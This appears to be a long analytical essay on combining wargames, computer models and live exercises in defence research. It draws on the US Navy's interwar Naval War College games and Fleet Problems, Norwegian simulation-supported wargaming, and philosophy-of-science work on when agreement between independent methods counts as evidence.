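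Other researchers have tried to model the decision-maker directly. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) sets out alternative "images" of how Soviet or US national leaders make decisions, and describes how to turn an imprecise image into a computer program that could explain its choices. An expert can then disagree with a particular reason. The space program uses prospect theory, from behavioural economics, in which people's attitude to risk is more complicated than in standard models of rational choice. In particular, people often take bigger risks when they are losing, which fits the aggression that RAND's designers expected from players at a disadvantage.

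Three games are too few to give a precise probability. If the political players forbade the barrier in two of them, an analyst could not justify entering 0.67 in a model. Alkire and colleagues point out that even the same person with the same information is unlikely to make the same decisions every time. Reddie and colleagues propose a more demanding solution, experimental wargaming, in which human play supplies data for models. They argue that security crises are too complex to model from first principles, and that history offers too few examples to make up for this. But the players know they are in a game, so the analyst still has to ask whether real leaders would behave the same way.

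### Taking the results back into the game

Once the analyst has an answer, the game's designers have to decide how to bring it into the game. One approach is to run a model during play and let it decide each battle. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the US Naval War College, advise caution in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. When an umpire rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, players can ask why and argue. They often accept the same ruling from a computer without question, even though it may depend on guesses, hidden in the code, about untested weapons. Players may also start trying to beat the algorithm instead of the opposing team.

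They would instead do the modelling beforehand. Designers usually know which kinds of combat are likely in a game, such as submarines meeting mines, so analysts can simulate these in advance and give the umpires a range of outcomes with probabilities. The college has held several forums at which military and scientific experts discussed the best available data and agreed on common probabilities. Umpires then look these up in a table during play. Compton and colleagues would also use models to calculate which sensors can detect which forces, since that depends mostly on physics and is hard for people to work out quickly.

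In the second carrier game, an umpire could use a table with two entries, 35 per cent for a submarine that meets only the close defences and 61 per cent for one that also has to cross the barrier. The umpire rolls for each submarine, and the players must accept the result. Anyone who doubts an entry can ask where it came from, and the team can add the objection to its question log.

### Running games and models in one study

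Compton described Pentagon studies that lasted six months, long enough to repeat the cycle several times, and included up to 30 games each. Every game had rigid rules for deciding results. Designers from the commercial board-game industry worked with analysts, subject experts and specialists in research methods. The teams used as few outside players as possible and brought in experts only where needed. Analysts sometimes built new models to test the games' assumptions.

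Rigid rules make this checking easier. If a rule gives an air defence battery a 60 per cent chance of stopping a missile, an analyst can test that number and the designers can correct it before the next game. An umpire's unrecorded opinion is much harder to test. A study could range from tactics to global strategy, so the teams needed different games for different levels. Their final product was a written explanation of why the results had come out as they did.

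Compton wrote that the studies directly affected war plans, major purchases and assessments of the balance between the United States and its rivals. The article doesn't name any of them, so readers outside the Pentagon can't check how much the studies changed, and Compton was an advocate of this approach inside it. The design is still a useful model because the analysts tested the games' assumptions while there was time to play again.

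Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, instead put the simulation inside the game. *Simulation-Supported Wargaming for Assessing Force Structures* (Evensen, Martinussen et al., 2022) describes more than a decade of such games for the Norwegian Army. In 2010, FFI used a fairly simple simulation to compare five very different designs for the country's land forces. Later games used more realistic simulations and lasted from a day to two weeks, with 10 to 100 players and a force of battalion to brigade size on each side.

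The method has three phases. First, the team agrees on the purpose, sets the scenario, calibrates the simulation and lists each side's forces. Next, the Norwegian side ("Blue") and the opposing side ("Red") make their plans without seeing each other's, and then fight. The computer tracks units, calculates what their sensors detect and works out the results of combat, while experienced umpires watch for errors and adjust the outcome if necessary. Finally, the analysts study both the planning and the battle.

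Over the years FFI paid more attention to Red's planning, because Norway's forces exist mainly to prevent a war and the effect of deterrence may not be visible in a battle. If Red drops a plan because of a particular Norwegian unit, that unit has been useful even if it never fires. Evensen and colleagues report that cheap changes to Norway's forces had a big effect on Red's plans in several games. The reports they cite are restricted, so outsiders can't judge how big the effect was.

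Simulations also produce "kill matrices", tables that show which units destroyed which. These tables depend on how the players chose to use their units and on the data in the simulation, so they are less objective than they look. They can also hide a unit's value. Short-range air defence might shoot down no helicopters because its presence made the enemy use them more cautiously. A submarine barrier that sinks nothing could be useless, or so effective that the enemy stayed away, and only notes from the enemy's planning room would show which.

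The main weakness is the small number of games. To compare two force designs properly, FFI would have to play each several times, with both sides free to improve their plans, but it often has time for only one game per design. One force might then do better because its commander made a good decision on the second day. Evensen and colleagues say that such games can identify major strengths and weaknesses but do not measure effectiveness precisely. An unexpected result often needs its own experiment, and separate studies should examine details such as a vehicle's armour.

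### Common failures

The most serious failure is to test only what the model already contains. Perla and Branting warned that campaign analysis has great difficulty revealing anything its models leave out. An analyst could run the first carrier model a million times, and no run would include a politician forbidding the barrier. More runs would make the results look more reliable without correcting that omission.

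A fixed enemy causes a similar problem. Evensen and colleagues describe Norwegian force designs whose supporters tested them by discussing set scenarios, without a team to play the enemy. The resulting forces suited the expected attack, but a real opponent could see the change and attack differently. RAND's space model allowed for this, since the simulated adversary could change weapons when defences improved.

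Another mistake is to replace a range of possible outcomes with its average. Davis, in *Exploratory Analysis*, complained that analysts too often suppress uncertainty in this way. With the barrier and the exercise's figure for the close defences, an average of 1.56 of the four submarines would fire. A planner who saw only that number would miss the 14 per cent chance that none fires and the roughly 2 per cent chance that all four do.

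Standard data can hide uncertainty too. In remarks from a 2016 workshop that appear in the Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019), Davis noted that the Pentagon's "data" ranged from facts to highly uncertain assumptions about commanders' decisions and the results of battles. Standardising them was useful because it stopped each office from choosing hidden assumptions that favoured its own programme. But if a game and a model use the same doubtful figure, their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right. The team should record the source of each important number and try other values for the ones that are guesses.

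Language models could make it much cheaper to repeat games, but they also make the first failure easier to commit. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes a project, made public in 2025, that connects language models to AFSIM, a combat simulation the US military commonly uses. Its test scenario had two friendly players and one enemy, and a person or a language model could fill each role. The team got a new military scenario running in less than two weeks and hopes to let commanders examine thousands of variations of a plan.

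That could help with problems like FFI's single game per design. But if language models fill every role, no human makes decisions, and by Perla and Branting's definition the activity is closer to analysis than to a wargame. A thousand runs would show how those language models behave in that simulation. To find out whether people behave similarly, the team could have human players take the same roles in a few games, much as RAND did with its space model, and look for choices the language models never made.

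## Testing the questions with real forces: the US Navy's games and exercises

Games and models both need figures for what crews and equipment can do, and someone eventually has to check those figures with real ships and aircraft. The US Navy did this between the world wars, about sixty years before Perla and Branting named the cycle of research. Officers played wargames at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, the fleet held a large exercise almost every year, and people and data moved between the games and the exercises. Advocates of wargaming often cite this period as wargaming's greatest success, because the same officers went on to defeat Japan.

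The Navy had last fought a conventional naval war in 1898, against Spain, and had little experience of aircraft or long-range submarines. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2017) uses the surviving records of the college's senior course to argue that gaming made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the fleet that won in the Pacific. Some naval writers credit the exercises instead. Two ideas, one about aircraft carriers and the other about the route to Manila, show how far the records support these claims.

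### How an idea reached the fleet

In the college's games, Blue stood for the United States, Orange for Japan and Red for Britain. In a strategic game, players handed in tracings of where their ships would go, and a plotter copied them onto a master chart. Players learned about the enemy only when the game director ruled that ships had come within sight of each other. Tactical games used a board and three-minute moves, with screens to hide what a commander couldn't have seen. The rules measured damage in hits from 14-inch shells. A large carrier could take twelve such hits before it sank, but two 100-pound bombs would wreck its flight deck.

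Findings about ships went to the General Board, a group of senior officers who set the broad requirements for new designs. The college's president sat on the Board until 1930 and afterwards sent it written comments, so the college's advice is better documented for the early 1930s than for the 1920s. The War Plans Division in Washington, which prepared for war with Japan, also collected reports of games and took only graduates of the college.

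The Navy called its large exercises Fleet Problems, and Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010) describes each in detail. The Navy held 21, from Fleet Problem I in 1923 to Fleet Problem XXI in 1940. Some accounts give 22, probably because the Navy had planned another. It cancelled Fleet Problem XXII because of the Second World War (The Tides of History, *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi*, 2020).

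The college revised its game rules every year using data from the fleet. Its staff also served as umpires in the Fleet Problems, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution by Jon Scott Logel, a professor at the college.

### Aircraft carriers

The college was gaming with carriers before the Navy had a useful one. In early 1924 the Navy's only carrier was the Langley, a converted coal ship that at first had room for eight aircraft. In a game that January and February, Blue had to escort a supply convoy from Guam to the Philippines. Each side had one carrier, and Blue put extra fighters on its tankers and battleships. At one point Blue had 41 fighters in the air. They drove off Orange's bombers but could refuel only on the carrier. The rules allowed one landing every two minutes, so landing all 41 would have taken 82 minutes. Seventeen ran out of fuel and came down in the sea.

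Friedman thinks Blue's air commander was almost certainly Captain Joseph Reeves, who soon became the college's head of tactics. In that job, Reeves saw a game in which two large American carriers faced six small British ones with about the same total number of aircraft. Both American carriers and four of the British ones lost their flight decks, so the two remaining British carriers gave Britain control of the air.

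In September 1925 Reeves took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons, which at the time meant mainly the aircraft on the Langley. He told the pilots that the ship would carry fourteen aircraft instead of eight, and later more. Until then the crew had lowered each aircraft into the hangar before the next one landed. Reeves had them push each one to the front of the deck and park it behind a protective wire barrier. The new method was much faster but more dangerous, and the pilots resented hearing about it from someone who wasn't a pilot.

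| Date | Source of the figure | Time to land one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | The college's game rules | 2 minutes |
| December 1925 | The Langley, without a barrier | 3.5 minutes, including stowing it below |
| August 1926 | The Langley, with a barrier | 90 seconds |
| 1933 | The college's game rules | 30 seconds |

Landing time limits how many aircraft a carrier can operate. If each aircraft can fly for two hours and they land one after another, the maximum is 120 minutes divided by the time each landing takes. That gives about 34 aircraft at the Langley's rate in 1925, 60 at two minutes per landing and 80 at 90 seconds. At 30 seconds the maximum would be 240, more than any carrier of the time could hold, so space on board becomes the limit.

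The last steps of this cycle are well documented. The crew measured the landing times at sea, and the college changed the rules for later games. The first step, the games' influence on Reeves, is less certain. He left no record of what he thought of them, and Friedman infers their influence from what Reeves did next. The method proved its value at Midway in 1942, when three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

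The games were a less reliable guide to ship design. A naval treaty of 1922 left the United States enough tonnage for three more carriers of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. In the games, a few bombs could disable a carrier of any size, and the fleet never had enough aircraft. In 1927 the college's president, William Pratt, stressed the need for numbers, and the General Board changed its recommendation from three medium-sized carriers to five small ones. The games hadn't settled the matter even in Newport, where two of the five officers consulted wanted small carriers, two wanted medium-sized ones and one wanted large ones.

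The Ranger, the first of the small carriers, had no armour and a planned speed of 29.6 knots. The Lexington and Saratoga, two huge carriers converted from unfinished battlecruisers, could reach about 33. They joined the fleet after the Board had made its choice, and Fleet Problem IX in 1929 showed the value of their speed. Reeves sent the Saratoga away from the main fleet on a fast run towards the Panama Canal, and its aircraft made a successful mock attack even though the defenders had more fighters. By 1931, with the Ranger still years from completion, the Navy no longer favoured the design.

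The college used evidence from both games and exercises to advise on the next carriers. Its new president, Harris Laning, advised that carriers would often have to operate away from the battleships and needed speed and some protection. In 1932 the college warned that carriers within sight of their own battleships generally lost their flight decks, although only one game that year had tested carriers in that role. By then the Board had chosen two larger, faster ships, the Yorktown and the Enterprise.

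The new ships also had equipment for landing aircraft at either end, in case bombs destroyed part of the flight deck, and a light wooden deck that the crew could patch. The Enterprise's crew repeatedly patched theirs during the war. It is hard to say how far the games were responsible for the wooden deck. Forrest Sherman, an officer at the college, had asked for a deck that could be repaired quickly, but designers also liked light decks because they saved weight.

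### The direct advance to Manila

The college's most famous result concerned a whole campaign. Until the mid-1930s, the Navy planned to begin a war with Japan by sailing from Hawaii straight to the Philippines. The fleet would relieve the American garrison, defeat the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan. Friedman calls this plan the "through ticket to Manila". On the way, the American fleet would have to pass islands that Japan had controlled since the First World War and could use as bases for aircraft, submarines and torpedo boats.

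The college expected Japan to use those forces to improve its odds in the final battle. Naval officers assumed that the strength of a line of battleships rose with the square of the number of ships. By that rule, fifteen American battleships were nearly three times as strong as nine Japanese ones (225 to 81). If torpedoes put six of the American ships out of action, the two sides would be equal.

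Each year the college held a "big game" that lasted a month. In the 1933 game the fleet fought its way to an anchorage in the southern Philippines. It was still stronger than the Japanese fleet, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships. Captain Wilbur van Auken, the head of the college's research department, pointed out that these ships would settle on the bottom as soon as they stopped pumping out water. No American dock nearer than Pearl Harbor could repair them. The damaged Japanese ships could return to their own shipyards, so Japan would end up with the stronger fleet.

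The number of torpedo hits in this argument came from the game's rules, and nobody knew how many there would be in a war. But anyone could look up the repair facilities. Manila had one floating dry dock, built for the battleships of 1907, and the battleships of the 1930s were about twice as large. The game was useful because the players had to continue past the battle and work out where to take the damaged ships.

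The college's president sent van Auken's analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the Navy, and it survives in the War Plans Division's files. In 1935 General Douglas MacArthur, then the Army's chief of staff, signed a joint war plan that no longer included relieving the Philippines. From that year the college's big games always involved capturing islands as bases. The Navy also began exercises to practise landing Marines on a defended shore. During the Second World War, American forces advanced across the Pacific from island to island.

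There is less evidence that the game caused the change, though Friedman is convinced that it did. He writes in the book that Admiral William Standley, as Chief of Naval Operations, took the result seriously and ordered a dramatic change in the war plan, and he repeats the claim in an essay for the Hoover Institution. But he also acknowledges in the book that the correspondence between the college and the War Plans Division is missing. When he discusses the game in detail, he is more cautious, writing that it is "difficult to avoid associating" the new policy with the game.

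Some officers had doubted the plan before the 1933 game. Van Auken had concluded in 1931 that the United States had neither the ships nor the bases for a war with Japan. In the Hoover Institution's webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman paraphrased an Army officer's comment that the Army had always known Manila would fall before the fleet arrived. The game probably gave the planners a concrete reason to drop the plan.

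A Fleet Problem couldn't test the whole plan, because it was too short to include a long campaign and usually concentrated on the battle between the main fleets. The Navy could still test parts of the new plan. In the landing exercises, ships' crews learned how to bombard a shore in support of Marines. In Fleet Problem XVI in 1935, crews experimented with refuelling carriers at sea, which a fleet needs to do when it is far from a base.

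### What exercises can measure and what distorts them

An exercise gives its most reliable results when people actually do the activity being studied. The Langley's crew landed real aircraft, so observers could time the landings with a watch. The fleet could also record how fast ships sailed together, how long they took to refuel and whether scouts found the enemy.

In Fleet Problem X in 1930, the Lexington's aircraft attacked the Saratoga and the Langley, and within about twenty minutes the umpires ruled that both carriers and all their aircraft had been destroyed. The exercise showed that the Lexington's pilots could find the other carriers and reach them in large numbers, but it couldn't measure the damage, which the umpires had to estimate. Walsh, in *The U.S. Navy's Fleet Problems of the Thirties*, quotes Nofi's report that almost everyone who watched concluded that the side that struck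 first would win. That conclusion depended on both the observed attack and the estimated damage.

The umpires' rules at sea came from the college's game rules. If a game and a Fleet Problem both suggested that a few bombs could disable a carrier, they might agree only because they used the same assumption. Supporters of aircraft and submarines also had an interest in the rules. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Nofi's history, they argued fiercely for higher chances of a hit and more damage per hit.

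Safety rules kept the Navy from answering some important questions in its exercises. In the college's games, Japan often attacked with torpedoes at night, so American officers knew about the danger. But the Navy seldom exercised at night for fear of fatal accidents, while the British and Japanese navies practised more. The Americans suffered badly in night battles around the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943. Only practice at sea could have shown crews how confusing such battles would be.

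Simulated weapons can hide faults in real ones. Before the war, the Navy developed a torpedo with a magnetic device meant to set off the explosive. It tested the device only once, and the result was misleading. Faulty torpedoes hampered American submarines in the first part of the war. No Fleet Problem could have revealed the fault, because the umpires who decided whether a torpedo sank a ship had to assume that the torpedo worked.

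A Fleet Problem was also an expensive chance to train thousands of people, so the organisers had to make sure that the two sides met. This made it a poor test of how hard it would be to find an enemy in the Pacific, which turned out to be one of the war's main difficulties. The organisers also let one ship stand for several, or one aircraft for a squadron, and used parts of the Caribbean to represent the western Pacific. According to StrategyPage, Nofi concluded that experiments and training for readiness don't mix well. Commanders who want to perform well have little reason to try something that might fail.

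The fleet also had to assume that its likely enemy was watching its exercises, whereas the college could try a risky idea in private. The Japanese navy listened to radio messages during the Fleet Problems and sometimes worked out parts of the American war plan.

### Credit for the college and the fleet

Walsh, who flew dive bombers in the Pacific war, wrote that "the fleet and not the college" developed the strategy and tactics of air warfare there. He cited Thomas Buell's biography of Admiral Raymond Spruance, one of the American commanders at Midway. Walsh is right that the fleet worked out much of the detail. Crews developed dive-bombing and fast deck handling by practising them, and the Saratoga's raid in 1929 persuaded many officers that carriers could operate independently. Even the college acknowledged in its rules that its games represented air tactics poorly.

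The same people worked at the college and in the fleet, so the two were not really rivals. Reeves had been the college's head of tactics before he changed the Langley's procedures and led the Saratoga's raid. The circular formation that American carriers used in the war also passed from the college to the fleet. Roscoe MacFall, a student at the college, devised it so that a large fleet could turn quickly and defend itself from every direction, and players may first have tried it in a game in November 1922. His classmate Chester Nimitz later became an aide to the fleet's commander and persuaded the fleet to adopt it, and by 1930 it was standard.

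Walsh's claim is much weaker on strategy, since the Fleet Problems couldn't represent the long campaign that the college played every year. The games also gave officers who weren't pilots, such as Spruance, some idea of what aircraft could do. He had been a cruiser officer, and studied and taught at the college before he commanded carriers.

The value of this education is difficult to measure. By 1941 all but one of the admirals commanding the fleet's combat formations had attended the college, so its graduates led the fleet in both the early defeats and the eventual victory, and there was almost nobody to compare them with. Logel thinks that the games succeeded by training officers' judgement and were never much good at prediction. He adds that Perla's account of games as part of a cycle reflects the computers and operations research of the 1980s. That is a fair warning about the period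 as a whole, although the work on the Langley follows the cycle closely.

Supporters of wargaming often quote later praise of the college by Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war. An essay for the Hoover Institution traces the remark to a 1960 lecture at the college, in which he recalled, long after the victory, that officers had re-enacted the war with Japan so often that nothing in it was a surprise. Logel prefers the evidence of a speech in Newport on 2 December 1941, in which Nimitz made the more modest claim that the college had improved its graduates' reasoning and helped them to work separately towards a common plan.

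The war did bring surprises. The games didn't include Japan's suicide attacks, the effect of radar on air defence or a fight for Guadalcanal. No game with surviving records included a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor. The college taught players to weigh likely gains against likely losses, and such a raid would have looked too risky.

The exercises did better on that question. Walsh describes a joint exercise with the Army in 1932 in which the Lexington and Saratoga left the main fleet, approached Oahu overnight and surprised the defenders with an air attack at dawn on a Sunday. In Fleet Problem XIV in 1933, the attacking side had orders to damage the base at Pearl Harbor. The Army defenders were on full alert, but the carriers avoided their patrols, and the umpires ruled that the raid had caused serious damage. Admiral Ernest King surprised the defenders again in Fleet Problem XIX in 1938,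 launching aircraft from the Saratoga 100 miles away. The fleet had shown three times that such an attack was possible, yet the base was still unprepared in December 1941. According to Walsh, a Japanese vice admiral told Admiral John Towers over dinner in the early 1950s that Japan had copied the idea from the American exercises, but this second-hand account is weak evidence of where Japan got its plan.

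The Navy neglected the protection of merchant ships in both its games and its exercises. The college played games about convoys, including the one in 1924, but these convoys mostly carried supplies for the battle fleet. StrategyPage lists convoy operations and anti-submarine warfare as gaps in the fleet's training. The Navy fitted sonar to its new destroyers, mainly to protect its battleships from Japanese submarines. The sonar later helped in the Atlantic, where German submarines attacked merchant convoys. But the Navy hadn't built ships specifically to escort convoys, because it hadn't expected to fight that kind of war.

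The close connection between the college and the Navy's leadership lasted only a few years. In October 1934 the Navy moved the college from the office of the Chief of Naval Operations to the part of the Navy that ran its schools. Friedman could not establish why. In 1935 the college's next president, Edward Kalbfus, sent advice on which ships to build without mentioning any game results. Three years later, the designers of new cruisers apparently didn't consult the college at all.

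### The Japanese comparison

In Newport's wargames, students played both sides, and the enemy team was free to ruin the plan. Friedman said in the webinar that Japanese navy wargames were, Friedman suspected, more like rehearsals, in which staff officers carried out their own plan and then asked what could go wrong. Friedman added that comparing different countries' games had proved difficult.

The best-known example is a game the Japanese navy held in May 1942, a month before Midway. Two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, described it in a memoir after the war. An umpire ruled that American bombers based on Midway had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the Akagi and the Kaga. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the nine hits to three, so that only the Kaga sank. The Kaga reappeared in the next part of the game. In the real battle, American aircraft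 sank both ships and two other Japanese carriers.

Ugaki's figure may have been more realistic than the umpire's, although people often tell this as a story about cheating. According to the introduction to Walsh's article, the high-altitude bombers at Midway hit only water. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The more serious mistake was to treat the game as support for the plan after changing an inconvenient result. The umpire's ruling could have led the staff to a better question, which was what would happen if enemy aircraft arrived while Japan's own were away attacking the island. They could have replayed that situation with American carriers nearby.

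Friedman also sees a difference in how the American and Japanese navies prepared for losses. American games lasted long enough to show that a Pacific campaign would use up huge numbers of aircraft, and the United States expanded pilot training before it entered the war. Japan trained few new pilots until 1944. The games may help to explain this difference, but the United States also had far more industry and could maintain larger reserves. Friedman makes a similar argument about Britain, whose navy relied less on games and fell behind in carrier aircraft. The Royal Navy also had to compete with the Royal Air Force for resources, which could also explain why it fell behind.

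### Later attempts

During the Cold War, the US Navy again tried to connect games and exercises. In 1981 its chief, Admiral Thomas Hayward, set up the Strategic Studies Group in Newport, where a few promising officers spent a year studying how to fight the Soviet navy. Much of their early work was about submarines. They proposed using American submarines, aircraft and surface ships together in northern waters, including against the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. This was meant to make the Soviet navy keep many of its forces near home to protect those submarines.

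The group used games to develop its ideas and discussed them with fleet commanders, who could try parts of them at sea. It was working on the same kind of problem as Perla and Branting's example of carriers and Soviet submarines. However, much of the public account of how the games affected the exercises comes from people who worked with the group, such as the analyst John Hanley. The results are also harder to judge than in the interwar case, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war the officers were studying.

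Halsey Alfa, a more recent research group at the Naval War College, brings students and faculty together to study a possible war in the western Pacific. It combines repeated two-sided games with quantitative analysis, so its method is close to the first two parts of the cycle. Outsiders can't follow one of its findings from a game to a trial at sea because most of its work is classified.

In 2016 Admiral Scott Swift, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, revived the Fleet Problems, giving commanders an opponent free to try to beat them. Large exercises had become less demanding since the Cold War. According to CIMSEC, a website on maritime security, Swift admitted that the Navy had not been practising realistically for a major war, including how to sink a modern enemy fleet. Nofi could reconstruct the original Fleet Problems from records in the college's archives, but the detailed results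 of the new ones remain classified. The public evidence that the new ones have changed later games or plans therefore comes mainly from the officers who ran the exercises.

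## How much it proves when game, model and exercise agree

Planners trust an answer more if a wargame, a model and an exercise all support it. They assume that the methods have different weaknesses: a game's result depends on who played it, a model leaves out most human choice, and safety rules restrict an exercise. They also assume that errors with different causes seldom lead to the same wrong answer. If both assumptions are true, the three methods are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

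Philosophers of science call a result "robust" when several independent methods lead to it. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) sets out the arithmetic. If three independent methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a conclusion depends on a chain of three steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that all three are right is only 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

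In the cycle of research, a game, a model and an exercise can each study a question separately, or one can build on another's findings. Perla and Branting wanted the findings from each method to shape the next, which makes the results less independent. In the carrier example, the analyst took a figure of 35 per cent from the exercise and put it in the model, and the umpires then used it in the second game. If the carriers do badly in that game, the result can't confirm the figure, because the umpires had already assumed it. A team can keep some independence by having each group write down its answer before it sees the others' results.

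### What the methods share

The first premise is mostly true, although Perla and Branting noted a tendency in all three methods to look for typical results, when surprises are common in war. The second premise is more doubtful, because a game and a model of the same problem often have a lot in common:

- **The scenario.** If both assume a week's warning of an attack, neither can show what happens with a day's warning.
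- **The database.** Both may use the same estimate of how often a missile hits.
- **The adjudication model.** The same equations may decide battles in both. Umpires may use them in an exercise too, as the US Navy's did between the world wars.
- **The sponsor.** An office that wants to buy a new ship may choose conditions that suit the ship every time.

Wimsatt called agreement that only looks independent "pseudorobustness". Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give an example from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers saw what seemed to be a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, using both electron and light microscopes and several ways of preserving the bacteria. But the methods shared a technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists later concluded that mesosomes didn't exist.

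A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it rests on the same assumption. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could pass traits between types of bacteria. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified material, which might have contained a little protein. Avery's team was right about DNA, but the six tests were weaker evidence than they looked.

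Stegenga and Menon add that sharing a well-established theory is harmless. By the same reasoning, a game and a model can both use a ship's measured top speed without making their agreement less convincing. Their agreement proves less when they share a guess, such as the hit rate of a missile that nobody has fired in combat.

### Counting repeated runs

Teams sometimes play one game several times and treat the repeated result as strong evidence. Suppose one side wins all *n* independent runs. If its true chance of winning each run is *p*, the chance of *n* wins in a row is *p* to the power *n*. Statisticians often set a lower limit at the value of *p* that would produce such a streak only 5 per cent of the time. This one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

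| Runs, all with the same result | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A side that wins four games out of four might therefore lose slightly more than half of a longer series. But the staff of a US combatant command hold at most one wargame per plan, according to Appleget, Kline and Burks. These commands run operations in a region or of a particular type. That one game pits the commander's favourite option against the enemy's most likely one.

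Luck can decide the result of a single run. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a class at the Naval War College in which a small force crippled a much stronger fleet, and the losing player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". The small force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, and it rolled five hits in a row, which happens about three times in 10,000.

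Real runs support even less than the table suggests. The formula assumes that each run is an independent, random draw, but organisers choose the players and often invite the same ones again. If 20 runs involved only four teams, and each team always played the same way, the bound would fall from 86 per cent to about 47. The runs also share their rules, map and forces. Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, partly because no lives are at stake and nothing happens after the last move. This bias affects every run, so more runs won't remove it. Even when every run gives the same result, the series shows only how often that result occurs in that game with that sort of player, and the frequency in a war may be very different.

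Counting how often a finding recurs across different games is riskier still. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in. The system mainly recorded senior experts' comments instead of what happened in play, and organisers kept inviting the same experts, so one person's opinion could count several times.

Rubel also gives a simple example in which two games both ended with the loss of several ships of one type. In the first, the umpires carefully assessed the ships' defences. In the second, they sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports. Together, the two games don't show that the ships are vulnerable. Rubel advises collecting different lessons from different games, such as a flaw in the chain of command from one and a shortage of weapons from another, and ignoring how many times something happened.

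### Combining a game, a model and an exercise

Agreement between different methods can be much stronger evidence than repeating one method, if the methods are independent. In an invented example, an analyst initially gives a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that a brigade's equipment will leave at least three days late if an attack shuts down the port's cargo-tracking system for 48 hours. A game, a model and a trial with port staff then each produce a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

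If the three results are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by three for each result. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 27:4, and the probability to 27/31, or 87 per cent.

Now suppose all three results depend on the game umpire's assumption that staff can't release cargo without the system. The analyst copied that assumption into the model, and the organisers of the trial told the staff to treat the cargo as frozen. The second and third results then add nothing, so the analyst should multiply the odds by three only once. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true even though every method supported it.

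Most real cases fall between complete independence and complete dependence, and Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises earlier work for comparing only those two extremes. Suppose that each method would support the port claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent if it were false, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. Suppose too that these rates include a 10 per cent chance of a shared mistake that would make all three methods support the claim whether or not it was true, and that the methods are otherwise independent. Agreement among all three then favours the claim by only about 6.7 to 1, and the probability that it is true is 62 per cent instead of 87.

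A small chance of a shared mistake weakens the evidence from agreement so much because three independent methods would rarely all be wrong together. With these figures, they would all support a false claim only 2.7 per cent of the time. The chance of a shared mistake raises that to 11 per cent.

Even when methods share no assumptions, adding up their results can mislead. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective, half of whose suspects come from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each clue alone points to La Jolla, because 60 per cent of the suspects from there have blond hair, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Given both clues, the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla falls from 50 to 33 per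 cent. Similarly, one study might support a war plan because tanker aircraft can refuel the fighters, and another because the same tankers can refuel the bombers. If there aren't enough tankers for both, the two studies together count against the plan.

Stegenga and Menon conclude that independent agreement does raise the probability of a claim, but that the gain is modest and researchers often can't tell whether they have it. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that defenders of agreement between models rely on a kind of independence that is unfeasible. Hudson denies that agreement has any special value, and thinks biologists gave up mesosomes because they came to trust one method more than the others. Hudson's objection matters for the cycle because one strong test can replace several different ones. A single trial that favoured the port claim by 27 to 1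 would be as strong evidence as the three independent results together. If the port's managers would let the team switch off the real system for two days, that might be a better use of money than another game and another model.

Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, suggests judging variety more practically, by asking which alternative explanations each new piece of evidence eliminates. After the port game, the obvious alternative is that the umpire's ruling caused the delay, and a trial in which staff are free to use paper records could eliminate it. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, points out that a second method can also provide back-up evidence if the assumptions behind the first test turn out to be wrong.

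### Physics or history

Before anyone can combine a game with other evidence, they have to decide what the game shows. Compton and Perla disagreed about this in War on the Rocks in October 2019. Compton wrote that wargame results were often too easy to falsify once someone examined their assumptions, and wanted analysts to test those assumptions with models. Perla and five CNA colleagues replied twelve days later. They agreed with combining the methods and said that Compton's process was precisely what Perla had proposed, but they objected to judging every tool by the standards of economics and the physical sciences. They traced that habit to Robert McNamara's time as defence secretary in the 1960s.

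Perla proposes history as an alternative standard. He and Branting had written in 1986 that physics was the model for analysis, but that people who want to learn from a game should study it as historians study events, for what people decided and why. Mobley, a naval officer, called games a source of "synthetic history" in the thesis *Beyond the Black Box* (1987). Rubel turned the idea into a method by borrowing three steps from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist. The analyst establishes what happened in the game, traces each event to the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, and judges whether the players chose suitable means.

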